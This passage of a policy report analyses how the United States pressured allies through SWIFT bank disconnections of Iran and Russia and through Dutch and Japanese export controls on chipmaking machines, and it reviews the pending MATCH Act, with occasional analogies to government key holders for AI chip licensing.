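Every European export through INSTEX needed a matching import from Iran, but American sanctions had stopped Europe from buying Iranian oil, the one product that could have paid for trade on a large scale. INSTEX's owners also limited it at first to food, medicine and medical goods, most of which the United States already exempted from sanctions. Even so, a US Treasury official warned in May 2019 that INSTEX and anyone associated with it could lose access to the American financial system. The owners blamed Iran for obstructing further transactions, while Iranian officials complained that the Europeans had offered too little.

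Even if INSTEX had worked perfectly, it could still have left most companies unprotected, because a manufacturer with American customers risked losing them by selling to Iran, however it was paid. Neither the blocking statute nor INSTEX penalized the United States for threatening such companies. The EU tried to fill this gap in 2023 with its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

### Russia in 2014 and 2022

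SWIFT has resisted political pressure when it faced weaker threats. In September 2014, after Russia's annexation of Crimea, the European Parliament asked the EU to consider excluding Russia from SWIFT. On 6 October SWIFT replied that it would not give in to political pressure to disconnect institutions, and that decisions on sanctions belonged to governments. EU governments did not order a disconnection, and Russia's banks stayed connected.

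When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, those governments changed their minds within days. On 26 February the European Commission, the United States and several allies announced that they would remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU put the ban into law in early March, and seven banks lost access on 12 March. The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, both of which handled Europe's payments for Russian energy. The EU added Sberbank in June.

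The legal instrument used against Russian banks closely resembled the one used against Iranian banks. Article 5h of Regulation 833/2014 prohibits financial messaging for listed banks. The ban also covers Russian companies more than half owned by a listed bank, according to the European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023). SWIFT removed more Russian banks in 2025, and in July of that year the EU prohibited its companies from doing any business with the listed banks.

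The Bank of Russia had belonged to SWIFT's wider oversight forum since 2012, but the forum gave it no power to stop any of this. A seat on a body that shares information helps little in a dispute over who may use the system. A share in a signing threshold would at least give its holder a formal vote.

| Episode | EU order to SWIFT | American threat to SWIFT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012 | Yes | Sanctions bill in Congress | About 30 banks disconnected |
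| Russia, 2014 | No | No law aimed at messaging for Russian banks | SWIFT refused |
| Iran, 2018 | No, and EU law forbade compliance with the American sanctions | Sanctions on SWIFT itself | Some banks suspended |
| Russia, 2022 | Yes | None reported | Listed banks disconnected |

In these four cases, SWIFT complied when it faced a European order or a direct American threat, and refused when it faced neither. Its refusal in 2014 is therefore weak evidence that it could withstand serious pressure. SWIFT also had a commercial reason to keep Russia's banks, which were far more important to its members than Iran's. Nobody knows whether it would still have refused if Washington had threatened its directors over Russia.

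### Iran's access since 2025

European and American policy on Iran's banks aligned again in 2025. In August, Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause of the nuclear deal that allowed any party to bring back the United Nations sanctions. The Security Council had 30 days to vote to continue the sanctions relief, but did not. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *"Snapback" of United Nations (UN), EU and UK Sanctions on Iran*.

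The EU went further than the UN required. From 29 September it restored its own earlier listings, including those of several major Iranian banks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3*. The 2012 messaging ban applies to everyone on the EU's lists, so SWIFT again had a legal duty to exclude these banks. SWIFT's page on sanctions covers the Russian removals of July 2025 but does not mention an Iranian disconnection that autumn.

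American policy has been less steady. In June 2026 the White House was trying to undo decades of sanctions as part of a deal to end its war with Iran, which left banks unsure what they were allowed to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026). By September the Treasury was again trying to isolate Iran and was pressing other countries' banks and regulators directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had sent teams around the world to press governments to cut economic ties with Iran, as CNA reported in *US Treasury chief Bessent claims successes in isolating Iran* (2026).

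The effects reached Iranian banks in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that month. The National reported that Turkey had revoked Bank Mellat's operating licence (*Turkey revokes operating licence of Iran's Mellat Bank amid US economic pressure*, 2026). Four days later, it reported that the UAE's central bank had barred Bank Melli Iran, which had eight branches in the country, from conducting transactions (*UAE Central Bank bars Bank Melli Iran from conducting transactions*, 2026).

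The US Treasury also proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the Emirati operations of Banque Misr, Egypt's second-largest bank. It estimated that those operations had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies with possible links to Iran's hidden banking networks, according to Iran International. In October the Treasury warned that it could penalise foreign banks without notice for serving Iran, as Geo News reported in *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026).

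These measures depend on foreign banks' need for dollars and can work without SWIFT's help. If SWIFT had refused to suspend the Iranian banks in 2018, Washington could have acted against the banks that received their messages, one at a time. That would have been slower, and some banks with little American business might have taken the risk, but SWIFT's refusal would not have restored Iran's access to the world's large banks.

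## How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking machines

The United States needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to help keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, because companies in those countries make many of the machines. Cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT had required only one company to act. Between 2018 and 2024, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to most of what the United States wanted on sales of new machines, but to much less on repairs to machines that Chinese factories already owned.

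### What ASML and Tokyo Electron make

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it. ASML makes lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron makes machines for most of the steps before and after lithography, including coating, deposition, etching and cleaning.

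Lithography machines differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the fab's process and is rarely much below 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine 193-nanometre light through a film of water (immersion), which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print features about 43 nanometres wide. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33, so at the same k they can print features about 12 nanometres wide.

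A fab can still make advanced chips with immersion DUV machines by exposing each layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but it works well enough that the United States, after stopping EUV sales to China, also asked for limits on DUV.

China cannot readily replace ASML. The company has a monopoly on EUV machines, and China's own lithography production meets only about 1 percent of its needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of Tokyo Electron's machines would be easier to replace. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and too few to replace Tokyo Electron's quickly.

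Chinese fabs also depend on both companies after delivery. ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at the fabs to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without these engineers, but argues that this is doubtful because most of them are Chinese and could work for the fabs instead, and Chinese suppliers might be able to replace some of the parts. Still, a government that controls servicing keeps some power over machines that have already been delivered, as a key holder does over a chip that needs its licence renewed.

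### The EUV licence that lapsed

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The Trump administration spent the next year trying to stop the sale, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020).

American officials looked for a way to block the sale of the EUV machine to China outright. Their export rules covered many foreign-made products bound for China if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found it fell below the threshold, according to one of Reuters' sources.

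With lobbying the only option left, US defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology when he visited the White House on 18 July. The export licence for the $150 million machine had expired on 30 June, before delivery, and the Dutch government did not renew it. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that the US ambassador later confirmed the pressure.

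The Dutch government gave no public reason and said only that such licences were at its discretion. It never had to announce a refusal, because ASML's new application was still pending in January 2020. The failed audit suggests that Washington had no rule that could have stopped the sale, although some later accounts, including Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), credit American rules with stopping it.

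American pressure probably stopped the sale, since the Dutch had approved it before the lobbying began and let the licence lapse afterwards. But nobody has reported a threat, and the intelligence report may simply have persuaded Rutte. Of the Dutch concessions, this one involved the most valuable machine and has the weakest evidence of coercion.

### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. It also barred "US persons", including American citizens and residents, from supporting advanced chip production there without permission. These rules did not forbid ASML to sell its Dutch-made machines. But they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff, as the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher,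 told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022).

The United States had acted alone, and many companies objected. They told BIS that foreign buyers would redesign their supply chains to avoid American products, and that Congress had said it preferred controls agreed with allies. BIS answered in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the danger from China's military modernisation was too urgent to wait for a formal agreement.

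But without such an agreement, Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the business that American ones had lost. An estimate published on JD Supra, a site for law firms' analyses, was that their help might have let China recover within a couple of years from controls that could otherwise have set it back by a decade. The United States therefore needed both countries to refuse to supply China. This was the equivalent of a forced block in a key scheme, and it would fail if any capable supplier did not take part.

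Bloomberg reported that the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, asked Schreinemacher on 1 June 2022 to stop ASML from selling DUV machines to China. When a member of parliament, Laurens Dassen, asked her about this, she said the conversation was confidential. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2022) records that she did agree the proposal might have motives other than security, particularly economic ones. Dassen also suggested that the Netherlands would bargain better as part of the EU. Schreinemacher replied that export control was a national power and the European Commission had no authority to act, though she wanted a united European approach.

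In late January 2023, after Rutte and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had each visited President Biden, newspapers reported that the three countries had reached an understanding. None of the countries published its terms. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had made no official announcement when Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, reviewed the reports in February.

### Japan's 23 items

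On 31 March 2023, METI announced plans to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment to Japan's export control list. The change took effect on 23 July. The items covered much more of the production process than lithography alone.

| Stage of chipmaking | Items added |
|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 |
| Lithography | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Heat treatment | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

Japanese exporters could use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions. For China and other destinations, they now needed a licence for each deal. METI did not ban sales to anyone, but it could refuse any licence.

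Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the controls were meant to stop military use of the technology and were not aimed at any particular country. He said Japan was meeting its responsibility as a technological nation to contribute to international peace. He did not present the controls as a response to an American request, but there is other evidence for one. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, publicly predicted in November 2022 that Japan and the Netherlands would follow the American lead, and the January 2023 talks took place before METI announced the controls.

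There is less public evidence of American pressure on Japan than on the Netherlands. Tokyo is not publicly known to have approved a sale and then reversed itself after American lobbying, as the Dutch government did with the EUV licence. Japan also had more reason than the Netherlands to worry about China's armed forces, which operate close to Japanese territory, so it may have wanted some of these controls anyway. But the timing and scope of the package make it hard to believe that Tokyo designed it without regard to Washington.

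China objected at once. In Beijing on 2 April 2023, Foreign Minister Qin Gang reminded his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, that the United States had once used bullying tactics against Japan's chip industry, and urged Japan not to help it do the same to China. In May, China's commerce ministry called the Japanese measures an abuse of export controls and reserved the right to respond. In July, three weeks before the Japanese measures took effect, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would require licences. Those rules applied to every country, so they could equally have been a response to the United States.

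### The Dutch rules of 2023

Schreinemacher set out the Dutch plans on 8 March 2023 in another letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). They covered the most advanced immersion DUV machines and certain deposition equipment. She gave national and international security as the reason, and said her government would judge each export by three aims:

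- keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as weapons
- avoiding undesirable long-term strategic dependence
- preserving Dutch technological leadership

These aims came from a framework that the Dutch cabinet had adopted on 18 December 2020, well before the reported American request about DUV machines, though after the lobbying over EUV. Dutch military intelligence had also warned in its annual reports that China was seeking Dutch knowledge of lithography. But Schreinemacher also wrote in her letter that talks with international partners had shown that the new controls were necessary.

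She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on goods with civilian and military uses. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could have blocked the proposal. The Netherlands therefore made its own list, which EU law allows on grounds of public security. Japan's 23 items also went beyond what Wassenaar had agreed. CSIS is therefore wrong to say that neither government can control equipment outside that arrangement.

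The rules took effect on 1 September 2023. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) described them as country-neutral, as Nishimura had described Japan's. The government also argued on commercial grounds that the measures could preserve a level playing field, because other countries had taken similar steps. Export controls reduce the exporter's sales, but Dutch companies would have less to fear from them if their Japanese and American rivals faced the same limits.

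ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect on its finances. Chinese customers could still buy many older DUV machines, and they had months to order the newer ones. These customers were expected to account for almost half of ASML's sales in the second half of 2023, according to ThePrint (2024).

### The licence revoked at the end of 2023

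ASML had a licence to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 it announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of that licence. The revocation covered two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and affected a small number of Chinese customers.

Bloomberg attributed the revocation to American pressure, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, US officials also approached ASML directly and the company cancelled some shipments at their request. ASML's statement mentions only the government's decision. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have halted deliveries before the government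 withdrew its permission.

Another member of parliament asked whether the Americans had requested the revocation and whether they had promised anything in return. The new trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024) that the cabinet did not comment on such talks. He also disclosed that the Netherlands had by then approved several exports of advanced equipment to China under the new rules, so the Dutch were not treating the licensing requirement as a ban.

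If Bloomberg is right, the late change to the Dutch decision is better evidence of American influence than the rules themselves. The Netherlands had decided what ASML could ship and until when, then changed that decision for a few machines weeks before the deadline. Washington gained little, because the customers already knew not to expect licences from January. The reports do not say whether American officials made any threats.

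### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

By this time the United States had a stronger legal position than in 2019. American export rules can apply to foreign-made products in two main ways. BIS had tightened one and was preparing to extend the other.

The de minimis rule applies to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Controlled parts are those that would themselves need an American licence for the same destination. A company can avoid the rule by buying more parts outside the United States.

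Whether the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers a product depends on how it was made. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the rule covers foreign goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. It can apply even if the goods contain no American parts. There are several such rules, each limited to particular goods, destinations or customers. The United States had used one since 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

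Suppose a Dutch company sells China a $150 million lithography machine that contains $30 million of controlled American parts. The American share is 20 percent. Whether the company needs an American licence depends on which test applies.

| American test | How it applies to this machine | American licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis, 25 percent | The limit is $37.5 million, and the parts are worth $30 million | No |
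| De minimis, 10 percent | The limit is $15 million | Yes |
| De minimis, 0 percent | One controlled American part is enough | Yes |
| FDPR | The value of the parts is irrelevant | Yes, if the machine or a chip inside it was made with the specified American technology |

In October 2023 BIS set the threshold for American content at zero for certain lithography machines, as Baker McKenzie explained to exporters. This changed the test that ASML's EUV machine had passed in 2019. ASML now needed American permission to supply two older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to a limited number of advanced Chinese fabs, even though the machines had not changed.

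A company could still escape the zero threshold by removing every controlled American part. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), BIS closed that route by applying an FDPR to specified machines bound for China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule covers such a machine if it contains a chip from a factory that uses certain American tools. BIS found those tools so common that exporters should presume any chip was made with them. To avoid the rule, the Dutch company would have to find chips from a factory that used none of these tools.

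ASML has reason to follow American rules because it buys parts from American suppliers, owns the American light-source maker Cymer and sells to American chipmakers. If it broke those rules, the United States could cut it off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets, according to ChinaTalk. Tokyo Electron is similarly exposed because it has American customers and uses American technology.

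The December 2024 rule also deals with software keys. BIS stated that a key that unlocks hardware or renews permission to use it falls under controls corresponding to those on the hardware. BIS was thinking of commercial products, such as chip-design software, and nobody has applied the provision to a licensing key shared among governments. But a future administration might use it to argue that a Japanese or Dutch key holder needs American permission before renewing a licence for AI chips in a third country.

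### The threat of 2024 and the exemption

In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing certain machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, Fortune reported. In July, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to give China access to advanced technology. The rule would let the United States restrict what those companies sold without Dutch or Japanese agreement.

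On 6 September the Dutch government announced that ASML would need a Dutch licence to export more types of DUV machine. Reinette Klever, who had become trade minister that summer, said she had acted "for reasons of security". The government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials would judge applications case by case and that the measure was "not an export ban".

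In practice, this moved licensing decisions from Washington to The Hague. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that the company would now apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government" for licenses to export the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The American zero threshold exempted machines exported from a country that put them on its own control list, so the Netherlands could remove the Americans from these decisions only by controlling the machines itself.

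The December rule offered a similar exemption. Its FDPR for chipmaking equipment required no American licence for exports from countries that were on an approved list or had introduced equivalent controls, unless the exporter's headquarters or parent company was in China or another embargoed country. The list of 33 countries included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS said the listed governments belonged to multilateral export control groups and had the authority to control the equipment.

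Judged by what the Netherlands and Japan could otherwise have expected, the exemption worked more as a threat than as a reward. Before October 2023 ASML could export these machines without American permission, so the exemption only restored what the United States had taken or threatened to take. The threat also remained, because BIS could shorten the list of exempt countries whenever it chose. The exemption was still very valuable to the two countries, which had introduced controls that South Korea had not. But BIS was not simply rewarding concessions, since the list also included many European countries that make little or no chipmaking equipment.

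Japan had to weigh the American threat against one from China. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared China would cut off minerals needed to make cars. Japan had reason to take the threat seriously, because Chinese exports of rare earth metals to Japan had fallen sharply during a territorial dispute in 2010. American officials were meanwhile working with Japan to secure other supplies of minerals.

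The two threats were to different companies. Tokyo Electron would suffer if Japan refused the United States, while Toyota might suffer if Japan gave in. A key holder could face the same choice between a dominant power that wants its signature and a rival that will punish it for signing. The companies or voters harmed by its decision may have nothing to do with AI chips.

China put pressure on the Netherlands too. The Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported in September 2024 that Beijing had threatened to shut ASML out of the Chinese market. Klever declined to confirm the report or discuss the possible damage, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen* (2024). Such a ban would have been expensive for ASML, but it would also have hurt China's chipmakers, which could not buy most of these machines elsewhere.

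### What the two governments held back

Both countries delayed. Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. ASML also had until the end of 2023 to ship machines under its existing licence. Chinese fabs bought heavily in the meantime, so the delay reduced what the controls could achieve.

The Netherlands and Japan were most reluctant to restrict servicing. American companies may not maintain machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could still do so in 2026, even for machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's revenue. It also matters more to China in the short run than new sales do, because a fab that cannot repair its machines loses existing production.

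The Dutch government did take the power to stop some of this work. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024) records that Klever told parliament in October 2024 that the licensing requirement covered specially designed spare parts, software and technology, and that the September change had extended it to servicing older machines. She added that requiring a licence did not mean the government would refuse it. When asked in the same exchange whether the United States had exerted pressure or made promises, she said that such talks were confidential and that the Netherlands made its own decisions.

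A licensing requirement suited a government under pressure from both Washington and Beijing. It could show Washington that it controlled the exports and tell Beijing that it had banned nothing. Licensing decisions were confidential, so neither could easily check how strict it was. A key holder would be less able to hide how strict it was, since a chip either receives a valid signature or does not. The key holder could still gain time by asking for more information or renewing licences for short periods.

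By 2026 Congress had lost patience, and the pending MATCH Act would apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to the Netherlands and Japan if they did not match American export controls, including those on servicing chipmaking machines.

### What moved each government

The best evidence that the Netherlands was coerced concerns the two older DUV models. The United States claimed the right to license them in October 2023, and less than a year later the Dutch government introduced its own licensing requirement, which removed the need for the American one. Klever said her government had come to see these machines as relevant to advanced military chips. That may be true, but Dutch officials had left them off the list only a year earlier, and the American claim explains the timing much better than a change of view does.

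It explains the earlier Dutch decisions less well. The United States had no legal control over the EUV machine in 2019, and the understanding of January 2023 came 18 months before the reported threat to use the FDPR. Dutch officials could have anticipated such a threat because they had seen what happened to Huawei's suppliers. But by then they also had their own security framework and intelligence warnings, so American pressure may mostly have affected how soon they acted and how far they went.

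For Japan, shared aims probably mattered more. Its controls covered 23 items across a wide range of equipment, and it introduced them before the Netherlands did and long before any public threat. When the threat came in 2024, Japan won an exemption without stopping Tokyo Electron from servicing Chinese fabs. The threat of Chinese retaliation may have helped by giving Japan a reason to refuse that American officials could understand. Those officials also needed Japan's cooperation in other disputes with China, which gave them a reason not to punish it.

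Both countries rely on the United States for defence, the Netherlands through NATO and Japan through a bilateral treaty under which it hosts tens of thousands of American troops. There is no public evidence that Washington threatened to reduce this protection over chipmaking machines, but it might not have needed to. A government that depends on American forces has reason to avoid quarrels with Washington, and if it fears China it also has reason to want the controls. Either motive could lead it to adopt them, and the public record does not show how much each mattered, particularly for Japan.

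Commercial interests mattered too. Dassen claimed in his questions to Klever that the United States had pressed the Dutch to block EUV sales while American companies kept selling advanced etching machines to China. He said Washington restricted those machines only after Dutch companies demanded equal treatment. Klever neither confirmed nor denied this. If Dassen was right, the Dutch got the American restrictions in return, and the outcome was partly a bargain over which country's companies would lose sales.

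CSIS concludes that the Dutch and Japanese governments acted "partly in response to U.S. pressure" while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof gave a similar account in January 2025, telling Bloomberg that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the Netherlands and the United States "are aligned" on China (*Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). That month his government announced that exports of certain measuring and inspection equipment would require a licence from 1 April, according to Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* (2025).

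## The MATCH Act and open Dutch resistance

In 2024 the United States threatened to apply its own export rules to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, then exempted both countries even though their companies could still service machines in China. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would take away much of American officials' discretion to grant such exemptions. If the Netherlands and Japan did not match American controls by a fixed date, the Commerce Department would have to impose them on Dutch and Japanese companies. Dutch ministers had long refused to discuss American pressure in public, but they have campaigned openly against this bill.

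Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the House version, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a complete replacement, dated 20 April, for his bill. It gives allies more time but adds a warning to their companies' executives.

### How the deadline works

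Under the replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), American officials would first identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines or components that no "country of concern", such as China, Russia or Iran, makes in large numbers and to the standard of the market leader. The officials would also list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

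Meanwhile, they would ask each allied supplier country to adopt two sets of controls. One would cover chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China except existing foreign-owned factories. The other would cover almost anything going to the listed factories and require a licence to service machines there. Allies would have to review export applications with a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the exporter gave a strong reason for approval.

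| Days after enactment | Date, if enacted on 31 December 2026 | What American officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 December 2026 | Begin talks with allies |
| 90 | 31 March 2027 | Finish identifying equipment and factories |
| 120 | 30 April 2027 | Report to Congress on the talks |
| 240 | 28 August 2027 | Certify that every ally complies, or list those that do not |
| 300 | 27 October 2027 | Do the same, if they have used the one extension |

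To get the 60-day extension, the Commerce Department would have to certify that an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. The department could not use the extension to accept weaker controls.

The Commerce Department would then extend American controls to equipment from the countries on the list. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines, as it does under the foreign direct product rule. It could also restrict what foreign companies do with American components. The substitute gives deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes, as an example of a possible chokepoint component. Finally, the department could remove allies' existing exemptions, including the one the Netherlands and Japan obtained in December 2024.

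### Letters to executives

When the new controls took effect, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to write to the chief executives of companies that make chokepoint equipment or components in allied countries. The letters would set out the controls, the companies' legal obligations and the penalties for violations. Under the export control law that the clause cites, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can be jailed for up to 20 years.

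BIS already sends "is-informed" letters to tell companies that particular exports need a licence. The MATCH Act substitute would make these letters compulsory, under the heading "compliance assistance". An executive at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven would then face a personal risk that the Dutch government could do little to remove. A Senate committee took a similar approach in 2012, when it backed penalties for SWIFT's directors.

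### What an ally gains by complying

American officials could lift their controls on an ally's exports if it adopted all the required controls after the deadline, but they would have to reimpose them within 60 days of determining that the ally had later weakened its own. All three texts use "may" for lifting controls and "shall" for reimposing them, so an ally that gave in late would have no guarantee of relief. It would do better to comply before the deadline, because the new controls would apply only to countries on the list.

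The House substitute also deals with the Dutch tactic of requiring licences without revealing how often officials refuse them. An ally could lose its relief if its "licensing administration policies or practices" weakened its controls. That would cover a country that required licences but privately approved most applications, provided the Americans could find out what it was approving. American officials would also have to show Congress how they would keep monitoring the ally.

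### Three versions of the bill

The press often reports that allies would have 150 days to comply. That figure comes from the U.S. House bill as introduced, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), and its Senate counterpart, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | H.R. 8170 as introduced | House substitute | S. 4281 |
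|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days | 240 days |
| Export licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Letters to foreign executives | No | Yes | No |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

The substitute is also softer on servicing. Both original bills would require officials to refuse permission to service machines in the listed factories. The substitute requires a licence for this work but does not explicitly require officials to deny one. A later clause has them review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. How officials interpret that phrase may affect a great deal of revenue for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

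The Senate bill emphasizes diplomacy more than the House versions do. It says the best path to alignment is an agreement reached partly through "positive incentives". Before extending controls to an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels with that country and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House versions would require officials to act unless they could certify that every ally had complied.

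### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors. Baumgartner's substitute is dated two days earlier, so the committee probably approved that text or something close to it.

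Supporters then looked for a faster route through the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article reposted by Senator Banks' office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act. That summer, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep the Act and two other chip bills in the final version. Semafor, which obtained their letter, reported that the White House opposed all three bills.

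By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a single text. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave his agreement, which seemed to clear the way for the MATCH Act. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, then said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until the following year if Congress could not amend it in time.

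As of that date the MATCH Act was not law, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would include it with a 150-day deadline, include it with a 240-day deadline or omit it. If the final bill leaves the Act out, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. That might delay the Act more than weaken it. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, is a co-sponsor, and Gallego expects enough support to continue restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

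### The case for the bill

The sponsors want to stop China from buying machines it cannot make, whichever country they come from. They also want equal treatment for American companies, and the Office of Senator Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) promises to "level the global playing field". Closing the servicing gap would hold ASML and Tokyo Electron to the same limits as American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The substitute also bars officials from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies.

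The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that allies have a coordination problem. Even a government that shares American fears about China does not want to be the first to give up such a large market, and the restrictions work only if all the allies act together. On this view, a common deadline could help the Netherlands and Japan adopt restrictions that both might prefer but neither would adopt alone. Giving up the trade would probably still be hard for both countries. Chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

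Supporters also want to stop Chinese companies from escaping controls by moving work to new subsidiaries. Officials currently assess many of these firms one at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that naming the parent companies in law would cover later subsidiaries and joint ventures automatically.

The coordination argument has some merit, but the Dutch government denies needing this kind of help. If the Netherlands and Japan wanted strict controls and only feared acting alone, they could agree on a joint date themselves, and they have had since 2023 to do so for servicing.

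### The case against it

Critics object to the United States deciding for its allies and to what the controls might do in China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made the first objection after talks in Washington in June. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," he said, as quoted in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He said existing cooperation with the United States did not rely on coercion, and that the bill threatened to change this.

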